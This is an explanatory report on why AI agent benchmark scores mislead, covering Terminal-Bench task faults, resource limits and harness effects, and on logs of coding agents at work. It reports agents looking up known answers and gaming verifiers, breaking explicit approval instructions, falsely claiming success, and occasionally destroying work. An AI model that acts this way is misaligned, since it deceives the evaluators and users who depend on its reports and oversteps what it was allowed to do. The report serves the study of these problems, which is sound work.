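An agent's pass rate can overstate or understate its skill. A faulty task can reject good work, a short time limit can cut the agent off, and an unsuitable harness can slow it down. An agent can also pass by finding the answer instead of working it out. On Terminal-Bench, several of these effects are larger than the gaps between the leading models.

### Faulty tasks

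People and language models reviewed the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 before its release, and the maintainers looked for ways to cheat. Even so, users filed more than 50 reports of faults within months. Buchanan and colleagues then audited all 89 tasks with three AI agents. One collected each task's files, earlier runs and user complaints, another looked for faults and drafted repairs, and a third ran the reference solution and challenged the findings. The maintainers decided what to change and repaired 28 tasks, some of which had more than one kind of fault.

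In 16 of the 28, the instruction and the tests disagreed. The usual example is `query-optimize`, which evidently asks the agent to make a database query run faster. According to Terminal-Bench, the instruction asked for PostgreSQL's dialect of the query language SQL, while the tests expected the Spark SQL dialect. But Buchanan and colleagues write that the tests required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instruction did not mention. Either fault could fail an agent whose query was fast and correct.

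Eight tasks allowed too little time, memory or processing power. `query-optimize` was among them, so the maintainers also changed its time limit. Another 12 tasks had drifted, meaning that something they depended on, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since the tasks were released. Drift would have affected `query-optimize` if the task had downloaded its database from a website that later closed.

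Averaged over all the agents in the audit, the repairs raised the overall benchmark score by about four points. Five tasks account for most of that gain. One of them requires a single file that works as a program in both C and Python, and its pass rate rose from 5% to 80%, mainly because the old tests had rejected valid answers. But the pass rate fell on ten of the repaired tasks, usually by a few points. In `overfull-hbox`, the tests had accepted wrong answers because a broken set-up left them no correct version to compare with the agent's work, and the pass rate dropped from 53% to 37% after the repair.

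The largest gain was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The same model gained only 0.9 points in Terminus 2, according to Snorkel AI. Part of this difference may be chance, but a task can also be faulty in only one harness. In an earlier audit, the Chinese company Z.ai found that a missing software package crashed Claude Code. Repairing the containers alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

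To see whether the repairs changed the ranking of 19 agents, Buchanan and colleagues used Spearman's coefficient, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical:

```
ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))
```

Here d is the number of places an agent moved and n is the number of agents. The result was 0.958, which corresponds to a typical move of one or two places, and no agent moved more than three. This suggests that comparisons between strong and weak agents are more reliable than comparisons between agents ranked close together. In Codex CLI, for example, GPT-5.4 led GPT-5.3-Codex by 2.7 points before the repairs and trailed it by 1.8 points afterwards.

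The simplest remedy for drift is to rerun every reference solution from time to time, because a solution that used to pass and now fails reveals the change. Disagreements between instructions and tests are harder to catch automatically. The AI auditors flagged about 35 tasks, 20 of which were on the final list of repairs, and missed eight others on that list. The kind of repair also matters, because adding the tests' hidden requirement to the instruction, as Z.ai usually did, tells the agent part of the answer. The maintainers of version 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution.

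Other benchmarks have faults too, as Terminal-Bench does. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a well-known test of changes to real software, are broken.

### Memory, time and the network

A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a ceiling, and the system kills it if it goes over the ceiling. When Anthropic began running Terminal-Bench 2.0, it set both to the amount recommended for each task, so even a brief spike could end a trial. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers raised the limits in stages and kept the model, harness and tasks the same:

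| Resource ceiling | Trials lost to infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | about +2 points, within the noise |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points |

Raising resources to about three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes, and many of the agents that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Beyond that, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because agents could use methods that the tighter limits ruled out. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using Python's built-in tools and succeed.

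The score with tight limits is the better guide for someone with a small rented server, and the score without limits is better for someone with a powerful workstation, but neither measures the model's true skill. Anthropic recommends that every benchmark specify both the guaranteed amount of computing resources and the ceiling, and suggests a ceiling of three times the guarantee for Terminal-Bench 2.0. It also advises readers to doubt any lead of less than three points unless the set-ups match.

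Chance makes small leads even less reliable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on another programming benchmark. Scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen.

Time limits can have a larger effect than memory. In the audit by Buchanan and colleagues, more than half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because time ran out, including 68% of failures in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI. About 12% of the trials that ran out of time passed anyway, because the verifier still ran. A slow connection to the model also uses up the agent's time. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its service was slower when busy, but did not measure the effect.

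Longer time limits raise scores, so testers have to use the same ones. Terminal-Bench (2025) removed a company's score because its agent had run with altered time limits, though the company appears to have acted in good faith.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than the tasks seemed to need, then chose limits that would not affect the scores. The leading models rarely reach the resulting eight-hour limit, and most remaining errors occur because a model refuses a task or exceeds its maximum output length.

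The new limits seem to have helped stronger models more. Claude Fable 5 scored the equivalent of about 25 of the 74 tasks in version 3.0 and 29 of the 66 in version 4.0, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored the equivalent of about 16 in both. The maintainers also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, so the limits may explain only part of this. Generous limits also hide differences in speed that users notice, because a model that takes six hours scores the same as one that takes ten minutes.

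### The same model in different harnesses

The results collected by Snorkel AI for version 2.1 include several models that ran both in their maker's own harness and in Terminus 2:

| Model | Maker's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.1% | 36.9% | 29.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 54.8% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 79.1% | 68.5% | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.1% | 63.8% | 6.3 |
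| GPT-5.5 | 83.2% | 78.0% | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 80.5% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.8% | 73.9% | −8.1 |

Models usually score higher in their maker's harness than in Terminus 2, but Gemini 3 Pro scores lower in Google's. The gaps for the two GPT-5.4 models are as large as the difference between a leading model and a mediocre one, mostly because these models work more slowly in Terminus 2 and run out of time. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times the normal time, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank from 30 points to 5 for GPT-5.4 mini.

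The harness may also matter less for newer models. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% in Codex CLI on the official leaderboard, and 87.3% in Terminus 2 when Vals AI tested it. Scores this high leave less room for a difference, though, so the harness might still matter on harder tasks.

Published scores for GPT-5.5 on version 2.1 range from 76.4% to 88.0%, excluding runs with harnesses built specially for the test. Vals AI reports the lowest, using Terminus 2. The official leaderboard lists 78.0% with the same harness and 83.2% with Codex CLI. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure, 88.0%, and notes that Anthropic reports between about 81% and 83% for GPT-5.5 with mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5 is 84.3%. GPT-5.5 is therefore nearly four points ahead of Fable 5 if a reader uses OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5, but one to three points behind if they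 use Anthropic's.

Companies' own figures tend to be higher than those on the official leaderboard. OpenAI reports 84.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna, against 75.7% on the leaderboard, and Anthropic reports 82.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, against 78.9%. The companies may have used higher effort settings, better-suited harnesses or more powerful machines. Their figures may well be achievable, but comparing them with someone else's run of a rival model is misleading.

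Safety refusals can also lower a benchmark score. In 20.9% of the trials behind Anthropic's 84.3% score for Fable 5, the model's safeguards triggered a refusal and Claude Opus 4.8 took over the task. Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, scored 88.0%, so the refusals probably lowered Fable 5's score by a few points. The lower figure is the relevant one for Fable 5 users, because the same refusals may occur in ordinary use.

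### Whether a harness reveals skill or supplies it

A harness can raise a score without any change to the model. *StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that divides a job into phases, such as planning, implementation and checking, each with written conditions for leaving it. When the agent tries to move on, the harness checks the conditions and blocks the move if they aren't met. It can also stop the agent from ending the session while obligations remain.

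GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% on version 2.1 in plain Codex CLI and 92.1% in the StateM harness. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 84.9% to 95.3% with the same switch, passing 424 of 445 trials in StateM. Reviewers flagged nine of those passes as possibly illegitimate, and without them the score is 93.3%. Even then, switching harnesses added far more than switching from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, which added 1.8 points in plain Codex.

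Two tasks show where such gains come from. In one, the agent has to set up a server to which people can upload a web page with Git. In plain Codex, GPT-5.5 could configure each component but failed all five trials. StateM did not let the agent finish until it had copied the project, changed it, uploaded the change and fetched the resulting page, as a good administrator would. With this check, the agent passed all five trials. In this task, the harness got the model to use skill it already had.

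The other task, inserting a sequence into DNA, also went from no passes to five. Several insertion points can be valid, but the tests accept only the left-most one, and the instruction does not mention this. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that repeated feedback during development can build such a convention into the harness, even if nobody reads the tests. A harness with the convention built in supplies part of the answer, but this does not help anyone whose problem follows a different convention.

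Results on other tasks suggest that much of StateM's advantage is specific to Terminal-Bench. The rules developed with GPT-5.5 did not help DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose score went from 82.7% to 82.0%. After about $37 of further adaptation, it reached 88.1%. Qin and colleagues also wrote new rules for six kinds of business task and tested them on held-out examples. The average score rose from 84.4% to 85.8%, a small gain compared with the nine or ten points on Terminal-Bench. The business tasks had only one run each, so even this gain is uncertain.

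A smaller change had little effect on Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, compared two nearly identical agents built on Codex. One had an instruction to keep working until the task was complete. The other had to stop and report when it was unsure, and a script then told it to continue without giving any advice. The second agent's score differed from the first's by between −1.5 and +2.25 points in four comparisons, which could easily be chance. On a set of visual puzzle games, the second agent scored 1.4 to 7.3 points higher in every comparison, though at a higher cost.

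Rodionov also found that a harness designed for those games beat the general one by about seven points, even with the strongest model and effort setting in the study. The game-specific harness organised the agent's notes and handled restarts, but added no facts about the games. The general agent could have done both tasks by itself, but did not always do them well.

The practical test is whether the improvement carries over to tasks the harness's developers have not seen. A habit such as checking a service from the user's side probably carries over, but a convention learned from one verifier does not. StateM's 95.3% reflects both kinds of improvement, so it is good evidence of what a tuned system can do on these 89 tasks and weaker evidence of how GPT-5.6 Sol would do on a home server.

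### Answers found and tests gamed

Many programming benchmarks use problems that the original developers have already solved in public. In July 2026, Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* reported that models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had begun to look up those solutions online, in the project's history or in installed packages. Scale changed the data to prevent this.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, measured how common such behaviour is. AI judges read 3,810 passing runs and recorded a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately obtained credit in an illegitimate way. These are the shares of tasks with at least one violation:

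| Benchmark | Older model | Mid-2026 model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic | 24% (Opus 4.7) | 73% (Fable 5) | 11% (Fable 5.1) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic | 1.5% (Opus 4.8) | 1.5% (Fable 5) | 3.0% (Fable 5.1) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI | 1.3% (GPT-5.5) | 12.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | |

The problem was far smaller on Terminal-Bench, probably because fewer of its tasks have a solution in the project's own files. The newest models also violated the rules much less on SWE-Bench Pro, although network access and other settings differed between models. A model can score lower because it follows the rules. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, but Fable 5 had violated the rules on 12 of those, so the raw scores would make the newer model look less capable.

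Violations can inflate a score by less than their frequency suggests, because an agent may look up an answer that it could have worked out. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro. Its score was 87.1%, so these runs account for about 55 points. When the testers hid the project's history and restricted internet access, the score fell by only 14 points, to 73.0%, so the model could evidently solve most of the problems without help. The same restrictions changed the older Opus 4.6's score by less than one point.

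Terminal-Bench scores have also had large corrections. Qin and colleagues cite an official submission in which GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort setting, scored 83.4% before review and 76.2% after, so the reviewers disallowed about 32 of its 371 passes.

Models can also fool some verifiers without any outside solution. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told three strong models to look for ways to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. Because they were told to cheat, this figure measures how many tasks are vulnerable, not how often agents exploit them in ordinary tests.

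The people who submit agents sometimes cheat as well. Terminal-Bench found one agent that contained stored solutions and another that came with copies of the tests, though its maker said they were included by accident. The maintainers now require records of all passing trials, have an AI judge examine them, and give a zero to any trial where the agent found the solution online.

Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench copies the agent's finished files to a separate container and runs the tests there, so the agent cannot read or alter the tests while it works. The maintainers also accept new tasks only after testing them with an agent that deliberately tries to cheat. Agents can still find solutions on the web, because they keep the internet access that real work often requires. The instructions tell them not to search for solutions to the task, and the maintainers call this instruction surprisingly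 effective.

In case studies by Luo and colleagues, an agent could still reach a protected answer by another route after the first was closed. They therefore recommend that maintainers run new trials after each repair and again examine the ones that pass, rather than only check that the old route no longer works.

A model's training data may also have included the answer, and the record of its run would show nothing suspicious. This is called contamination, and its effect on Terminal-Bench scores is unknown. For its benchmark, Scale chose software whose licences it expects to keep the code out of training data, but they do not guarantee this. New or private tasks protect better against contamination, although outsiders cannot inspect private ones for faults.

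### Which errors flatter a model

Faulty tasks, tight limits and slow harnesses mostly make models look worse than they are, while looked-up answers, gamed tests, contamination and harnesses tuned to the benchmark make them look better. The balance has shifted. In early 2026, Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores were probably too low overall, since later repairs alone added about four points and many agents ran out of time. By the summer, version 2.1 had corrected much of this underestimate, but some newer models had become better at finding shortcuts. GPT-5.6 Sol lost seven points under review, more than the repairs added on average.

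Adding these errors together can correct for the same one twice. For example, a longer time limit can remove most of a harness gap. Looked-up answers do not always exaggerate an agent's usefulness, since a competent person would also look up the manual for an unfamiliar router or a published fix for a known fault in its software. However, the score is misleading when the user's own problem has no published answer.

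## Records of agents at work in companies

When employees give an agent a job, no verifier checks the result, so somebody has to decide afterwards whether the agent succeeded. Much of the evidence about such work comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which can see how people use their programs. Researchers outside these companies have also studied thousands of sessions that programmers made public.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

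In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them without any help, up from 23% in March. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to OpenAI's November report. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
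| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By mid-October, over two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. OpenAI asked 101 employees what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's staff and 30% of its computing power. The trades were hypothetical, but such answers can make sense even if agents fail at half of their longer tasks, because a researcher with four agents can discard the failures if they are easy to recognise. OpenAI warns that employees may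 have given agents a different mix of tasks as the models improved.

A change in the mix of tasks can move the success rate by itself. If half of an agent's tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, the rates in the table would give an average of 52%. If monitoring grew to four tasks in five, the average would rise to 68% even if the agent got no better at either. People may also give a better agent harder work, which would lower its success rate. So the doubling since March is good evidence that agents became more useful at OpenAI, but it could overstate or understate how much their ability improved.

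OpenAI sorts these tasks by purpose, so the shell's part in them has to be inferred from how people normally do such work. To monitor a training run, an agent might use these two commands:

```
tail -n 20 train.log
nvidia-smi
```

The first command prints the latest lines of the log, which show whether the model's errors are still shrinking, and the second shows whether the graphics chips are busy. Neither command changes anything. Launching a run also goes through the shell, but the agent must choose the right data, settings and machines, and a wrong choice may go unnoticed for hours. For serving code, the agent uses the shell mainly to build and test what it has written. All these tasks involve some shell work, but the success rate seems to depend more on what else the agent has to get right than on whether it can type the commands.

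Monitoring may also be easier to score well on. If most training runs are healthy, an agent that always reports no problems will usually be correct. The 79% would be more informative alongside the share of failing runs that agents caught.

An AI system also decided what counted as a success. According to OpenAI's September report, a classifier, itself an agent, looked for evidence of how each task had ended, and the results left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The length of each task was also an estimate. If the classifier could not judge a third of the tasks, for example, a 46% success rate among the rest would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 31% to 64%. OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so the uncertainty in its later figures may differ.

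The September report also shows that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months, so most of these successes were not unaided. Work that looks complete can also contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. If a researcher finds such a mistake a week later, the session may still be recorded as a success.

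Google has published similar figures. Naam calculates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment to allow for requests that may have been ambiguous or impossible and tools that may have failed. Colleagues' requests don't come with reference solutions, so an agent's success rate at work can be low for reasons that have little to do with the agent.

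### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured how long Claude Code works on a user's message before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand of these stretches lasted over 45 minutes in early January, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier, and became somewhat shorter afterwards.

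These times are a poor measure of skill because a faster model finishes the same job sooner, and a command that hangs makes a stretch of work longer. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction.

New users let Claude Code run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people switch from approving each action to watching for problems, which fits both trends. But experienced users may also attempt harder jobs, which need more corrections.

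Anthropic could examine only single actions by other companies' agents built on Claude. It had Claude classify almost a million of them, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The programming sessions in the public collection described below average about 110 tool calls, so at that rate an average session would include about one irreversible action. The true figure for programming may well be lower, because version control makes most edits reversible. The 0.8% is also not a rate of harm, because an irreversible action can be what the user wanted.

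The public collection, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), contains almost 18,000 sessions, up to September 2026, from programmers who agreed to publish their logs. More than 45% of the agents' tool calls were shell commands, mostly for handling files and version control. In the Claude Code sessions, the median stretch of work lasted about 20 seconds and about one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, which is broadly in line with Anthropic's results.

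The two sources differ on whether the agent or its users stop the work more often. Anthropic reported that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In the public sessions, it asked in about 3% of stretches, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The users, tasks and model versions differ, and the definition of a question may too. Still, for anyone who relies on the agent to ask before it does something doubtful, the independent figure deserves at least as much weight as Anthropic's.

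### Approving commands without reading them

By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August, the rate was 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people had stopped reading the requests.

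In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work without knowing what it was measuring, and at some point replaced the text of one approval request with an obviously dangerous command. @IT's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由* reports that 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that people become less attentive as requests accumulate. The testers' own files were not at risk, so people working on their own servers may be more careful.

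Anthropic tested its "auto mode" on the same commands. In this mode, a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed six that the testers had rejected.

Real sessions showed a similar pattern. Anthropic took sessions from May and June that its safety monitoring had flagged and had a model score the damage in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rates for all sessions must be far lower, because these sessions were flagged as suspicious. The two modes also can't be compared fairly, because people may choose manual approval when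 their work is risky.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual subscribers and small teams on 14 August, although the mode's classifier still missed one dangerous command in nine. The company has a commercial interest in letting its agent work longer without pausing. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026), it still advises people to review high-risk changes themselves, such as those to live systems.

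### What programmers complained about

An AI judge scored each public session from 0 to 100 on how well it had gone. The average was 73.2, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. Two people who rated a sample of 100 sessions gave an average of 78.3. A session can score 50 with much of the work undone, so these scores are not pass rates. Users interrupted, corrected or rejected the agent's work in about half of all exchanges.

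Sessions that people abandon may never enter the collection. Baumann and colleagues estimated the effect by assuming that a share a of all sessions was missing and deserved a score of zero:

```
true average = (1 − a) × 73.2
```

If a tenth of the sessions were missing, the average would be 65.9, and if three tenths were missing, it would be 51.2. Nobody knows what share is missing, but the calculation shows how much unrecorded failures could lower the average.

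*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on what went wrong. It covers 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, drawn from an early release of the same collection and from other public logs. A language model searched the logs for problems that a user had visibly objected to and found 16,118. Over 8,000 of the sessions took place on the command line, and the rest in graphical code editors.

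Malformed commands, wrong paths and similar slips made up only 4.3% of the problems on the command line. In almost half of the problems, the agent broke an explicit instruction, for example by continuing without waiting for required approval. In 27%, it misreported its own work, typically by claiming a success that the user contradicted in the next message. A problem could belong to more than one group. Agents fixed about a fifth of the slips whose outcome was logged without being prompted, compared with 3% for problems of all kinds, probably because slips tend to produce error messages.

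Most of the problems only wasted time and reduced trust. About 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 problems (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. Unlike news reports, these logs include uneventful sessions, so we can estimate that hard-to-reverse damage occurred about once in 1,900 sessions. With only 11 cases, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the rate anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 3,700.

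Even this range is too narrow. The model that judged severity agreed with human experts only 64% of the time, a serious weakness when the result rests on 11 cases. The count also omits damage that nobody noticed or mentioned. The programmers worked on public projects, most of which have copies elsewhere, so an administrator with a single live server could suffer permanent damage more often.

### Which way the records are biased

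People tend to give agents jobs they expect them to manage, which raises the success rate. They also fix small faults themselves without telling the agent, so the log doesn't include those failures. Impossible requests and broken tools lower the rate. The size of these effects is unknown, and they may change as users learn what their agents can do. For example, a programmer who has seen an agent fail twice at serving code may never ask for it again, which would raise the recorded success rate.

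The results also depend on who contributes sessions, and programmers who publish theirs are early adopters. In the April release of *SWE-chat*, 44% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the finished project. By September, the collection was about three times as large and the figure was 59%. Better agents may explain part of the rise, and so may the new participants.

OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to publish about products they sell. OpenAI's figure of 25% for serving code is fairly credible because a company has little motive to invent a weak result. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval needs more outside checking because it supports a decision the company had already made. Naam complains that Anthropic releases less detail than OpenAI and had METR remove the most telling evidence from a review of Anthropic's internal data.

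AI judges add errors that may not cancel out. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce that found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of the public sessions. Tang and colleagues counted about 18 misreports for every 100 sessions. Their figure counts separate problems rather than sessions, and comes from a partly different set of logs, but the tenfold gap probably also reflects different ideas of what counts as a false report.

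### Problems that return the next day

A test starts each trial in a fresh container, so a mistake in one trial cannot affect the next. At work, successive sessions use the same computer and project, and faults can carry over. Tang and colleagues found that a session had a problem 52% of the time when the previous session on the same project had one, and 34% of the time when it did not. Some projects are harder than others, which would produce this pattern even if no faults carried over.

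Malformed commands and wrong paths recurred most strongly from one session to the next. When two successive sessions both had problems, an error of this kind was about four times as likely as usual in the second if the first had one too. This is probably because the cause stays on the machine. If a program is installed in an unusual folder, an agent with no memory of the previous session will look in the wrong place again. The user can often prevent this by putting the correct path in the instructions the agent reads at the start of each session.

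## Whether skill in the shell predicts skill at other work

Companies also want agents for accounting, research and other work in which typing commands plays a small part. Terminal-Bench scores would help them choose an agent if shell skill were a good sign of general competence. The argument that it is rests on three premises:

- A shell gives an agent access to most software.
- Shell tasks require an agent to plan, read feedback, recover from errors and know when to stop.
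- An agent that does these things well in a shell also does them well elsewhere.

The counter-argument is that shell work is unusually easy to train for. It consists of text, and manuals and forum posts document it thoroughly. Most commands return a result within seconds, and a program can check the outcome, so developers can train a model on thousands of tasks and reward each success. Few of these advantages apply to negotiating a contract or interviewing a witness, so a model with high shell scores could be much less skilled at such work.

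### What a shell gives access to

The premise about access is mostly true. For example, an agent can edit a spreadsheet without opening a spreadsheet program:

```
python3 -c "import openpyxl as x; b = x.load_workbook('budget.xlsx'); b.active['B2'] = 1200; b.save('budget.xlsx')"
```

If the machine has the Python package `openpyxl`, this command sets cell B2 of a budget to 1,200. Being able to run such commands seems to help. On MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. The difference is eight of 101 tasks, and the two programs differ in other ways besides shell access. Even in Codex, Astra failed about five tasks in six. The agent still has to work out which number belongs in cell B2, and ShellBench's office tasks are hard for much the same reason.

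### Recovering from errors and knowing when to stop

Terminal scores depend on how well a model recovers from errors. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on practice tasks and saved the state of the machine whenever the model failed. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, continued from the saved state, and the researchers trained the small model to imitate the successful repairs. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and is trained to repeat what succeeded. During this stage, the small model also practised recovering from its own failures.

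The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20.2% to 34.8%. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which left out the recovery practice, it reached 28.0%. The gap between the two methods is only about six tasks, so its size is uncertain. The trained model was still poor at recovery, and for every kind of error except mistaken commands, it recovered at most 32% of the time.

An agent can score well yet fail to stop when it should. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model of the same name on 15,000 terminal tasks. The reward for each attempt was the number of tests it passed divided by 20, so partial solutions got some credit. Reinforcement learning raised T1's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% to 64.0%, but it also tripled the average number of turns, from 31.5 to 94.4. On six of the tasks it failed, T1 continued for 164 to 473 turns until time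 ran out, while GPT-5.6 Sol used 6 to 40.

### Whether terminal training helps elsewhere

If good habits carry over from the shell, training a model on terminal tasks should also improve its other work. Two studies with some of the largest terminal gains did not test this. In February 2026, Pi and colleagues raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.4% to 27.4%, but they did not test the trained model on anything else. The T1 study used two further benchmarks, but both consist of terminal tasks.

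The results by category give some idea of the limits. Pi and colleagues' training data included about 163,000 maths problems in a terminal format, yet the trained model solved none of the benchmark's four maths tasks and none of its seven scientific-computing tasks. Xie and colleagues quote a score of 41.9% for the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, compared with 29.1% for the model it started from. But the training data included about 32,000 software-repair problems, so the gain may not have come from shell practice.

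T1 also shows how specialised training can make a score misleading. In the same harness, T1 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 64.0% to 51.5%. But on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, T1 earned an average of 27.9% of the available credit, while Sonnet 4.6 earned 37.3%. A company that chose T1 for its Terminal-Bench score would have got the weaker agent for long terminal jobs.

Xie and colleagues did test their model on other work, and it improved:

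| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (school competition maths) | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| SpreadsheetBench Verified | 37.8% | 48.8% |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 17.3% | 20.4% |

These results are the best evidence that terminal training can improve other skills, but they have two weaknesses. Each AIME has 30 problems, so the 20-point gain amounts to only six problems. The model also learned from thousands of solutions by DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its reasoning may have improved because of those solutions rather than practice in a shell.

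*Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that training on about 4,000 terminal and software tasks changed a model's scores on AIME 2026 and on following instructions by less than half a point, and raised a programming score by 2.3 points. The model had already been trained as an agent, so it may have had less left to learn.

Transfer between terminal work and programming is easier to find. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), training on software projects raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 47.0% to 50.0%. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) found that terminal training helped on SWE-bench in the same harness. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) reported larger gains in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,000 programming tasks and 700 terminal tasks, and its scores rose by 4.7 to 20 points on all six benchmarks they tried.

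Mehta and colleagues compared the model's work before and after training. Before training, it usually built most of what a task asked for but missed a detail. In one task with 20 requirements, it wrote two functions correctly but put them in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model more often checked its work against every requirement. The researchers conclude that it had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new facts about programming. This is plausible, but they mostly read cases in which training had turned a failure into a success, and all six benchmarks involve programming or terminal work. The researchers also work for Surge AI, which sells training data.

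Such habits would also be useful in an office, and there is some evidence that they transfer from office work to programming. Mehta and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by their own group in which training on office tasks, with no programming, raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. In *AgentRL*, practice in an online shop helped as much on operating-system tasks as practice on those tasks did, which also suggests shared habits. Neither experiment tested whether shell practice improves office work.

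### Scientific research in a terminal

Stanford researchers and the Terminal-Bench team released Terminal-Bench-Science in August 2026. It applies Terminal-Bench's format to scientific work. Scientists propose tasks from their own research, and reviewers check that each is realistic, hard for current agents and possible to mark automatically. The benchmark has 70 tasks, chosen from 920 proposals: 19 in the life sciences, 17 each in the physical and mathematical sciences, nine in engineering and eight in the Earth sciences.

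In one task, the agent has to decide how each of 40 meltwater lakes on the Greenland ice sheet drained. It gets satellite images from the melt season and a written guide for experts. It needs the shell to open and process the images, but most of the difficulty is probably in interpreting them. A lake that appears to shrink between two images may have drained, or a cloud may have covered part of it.

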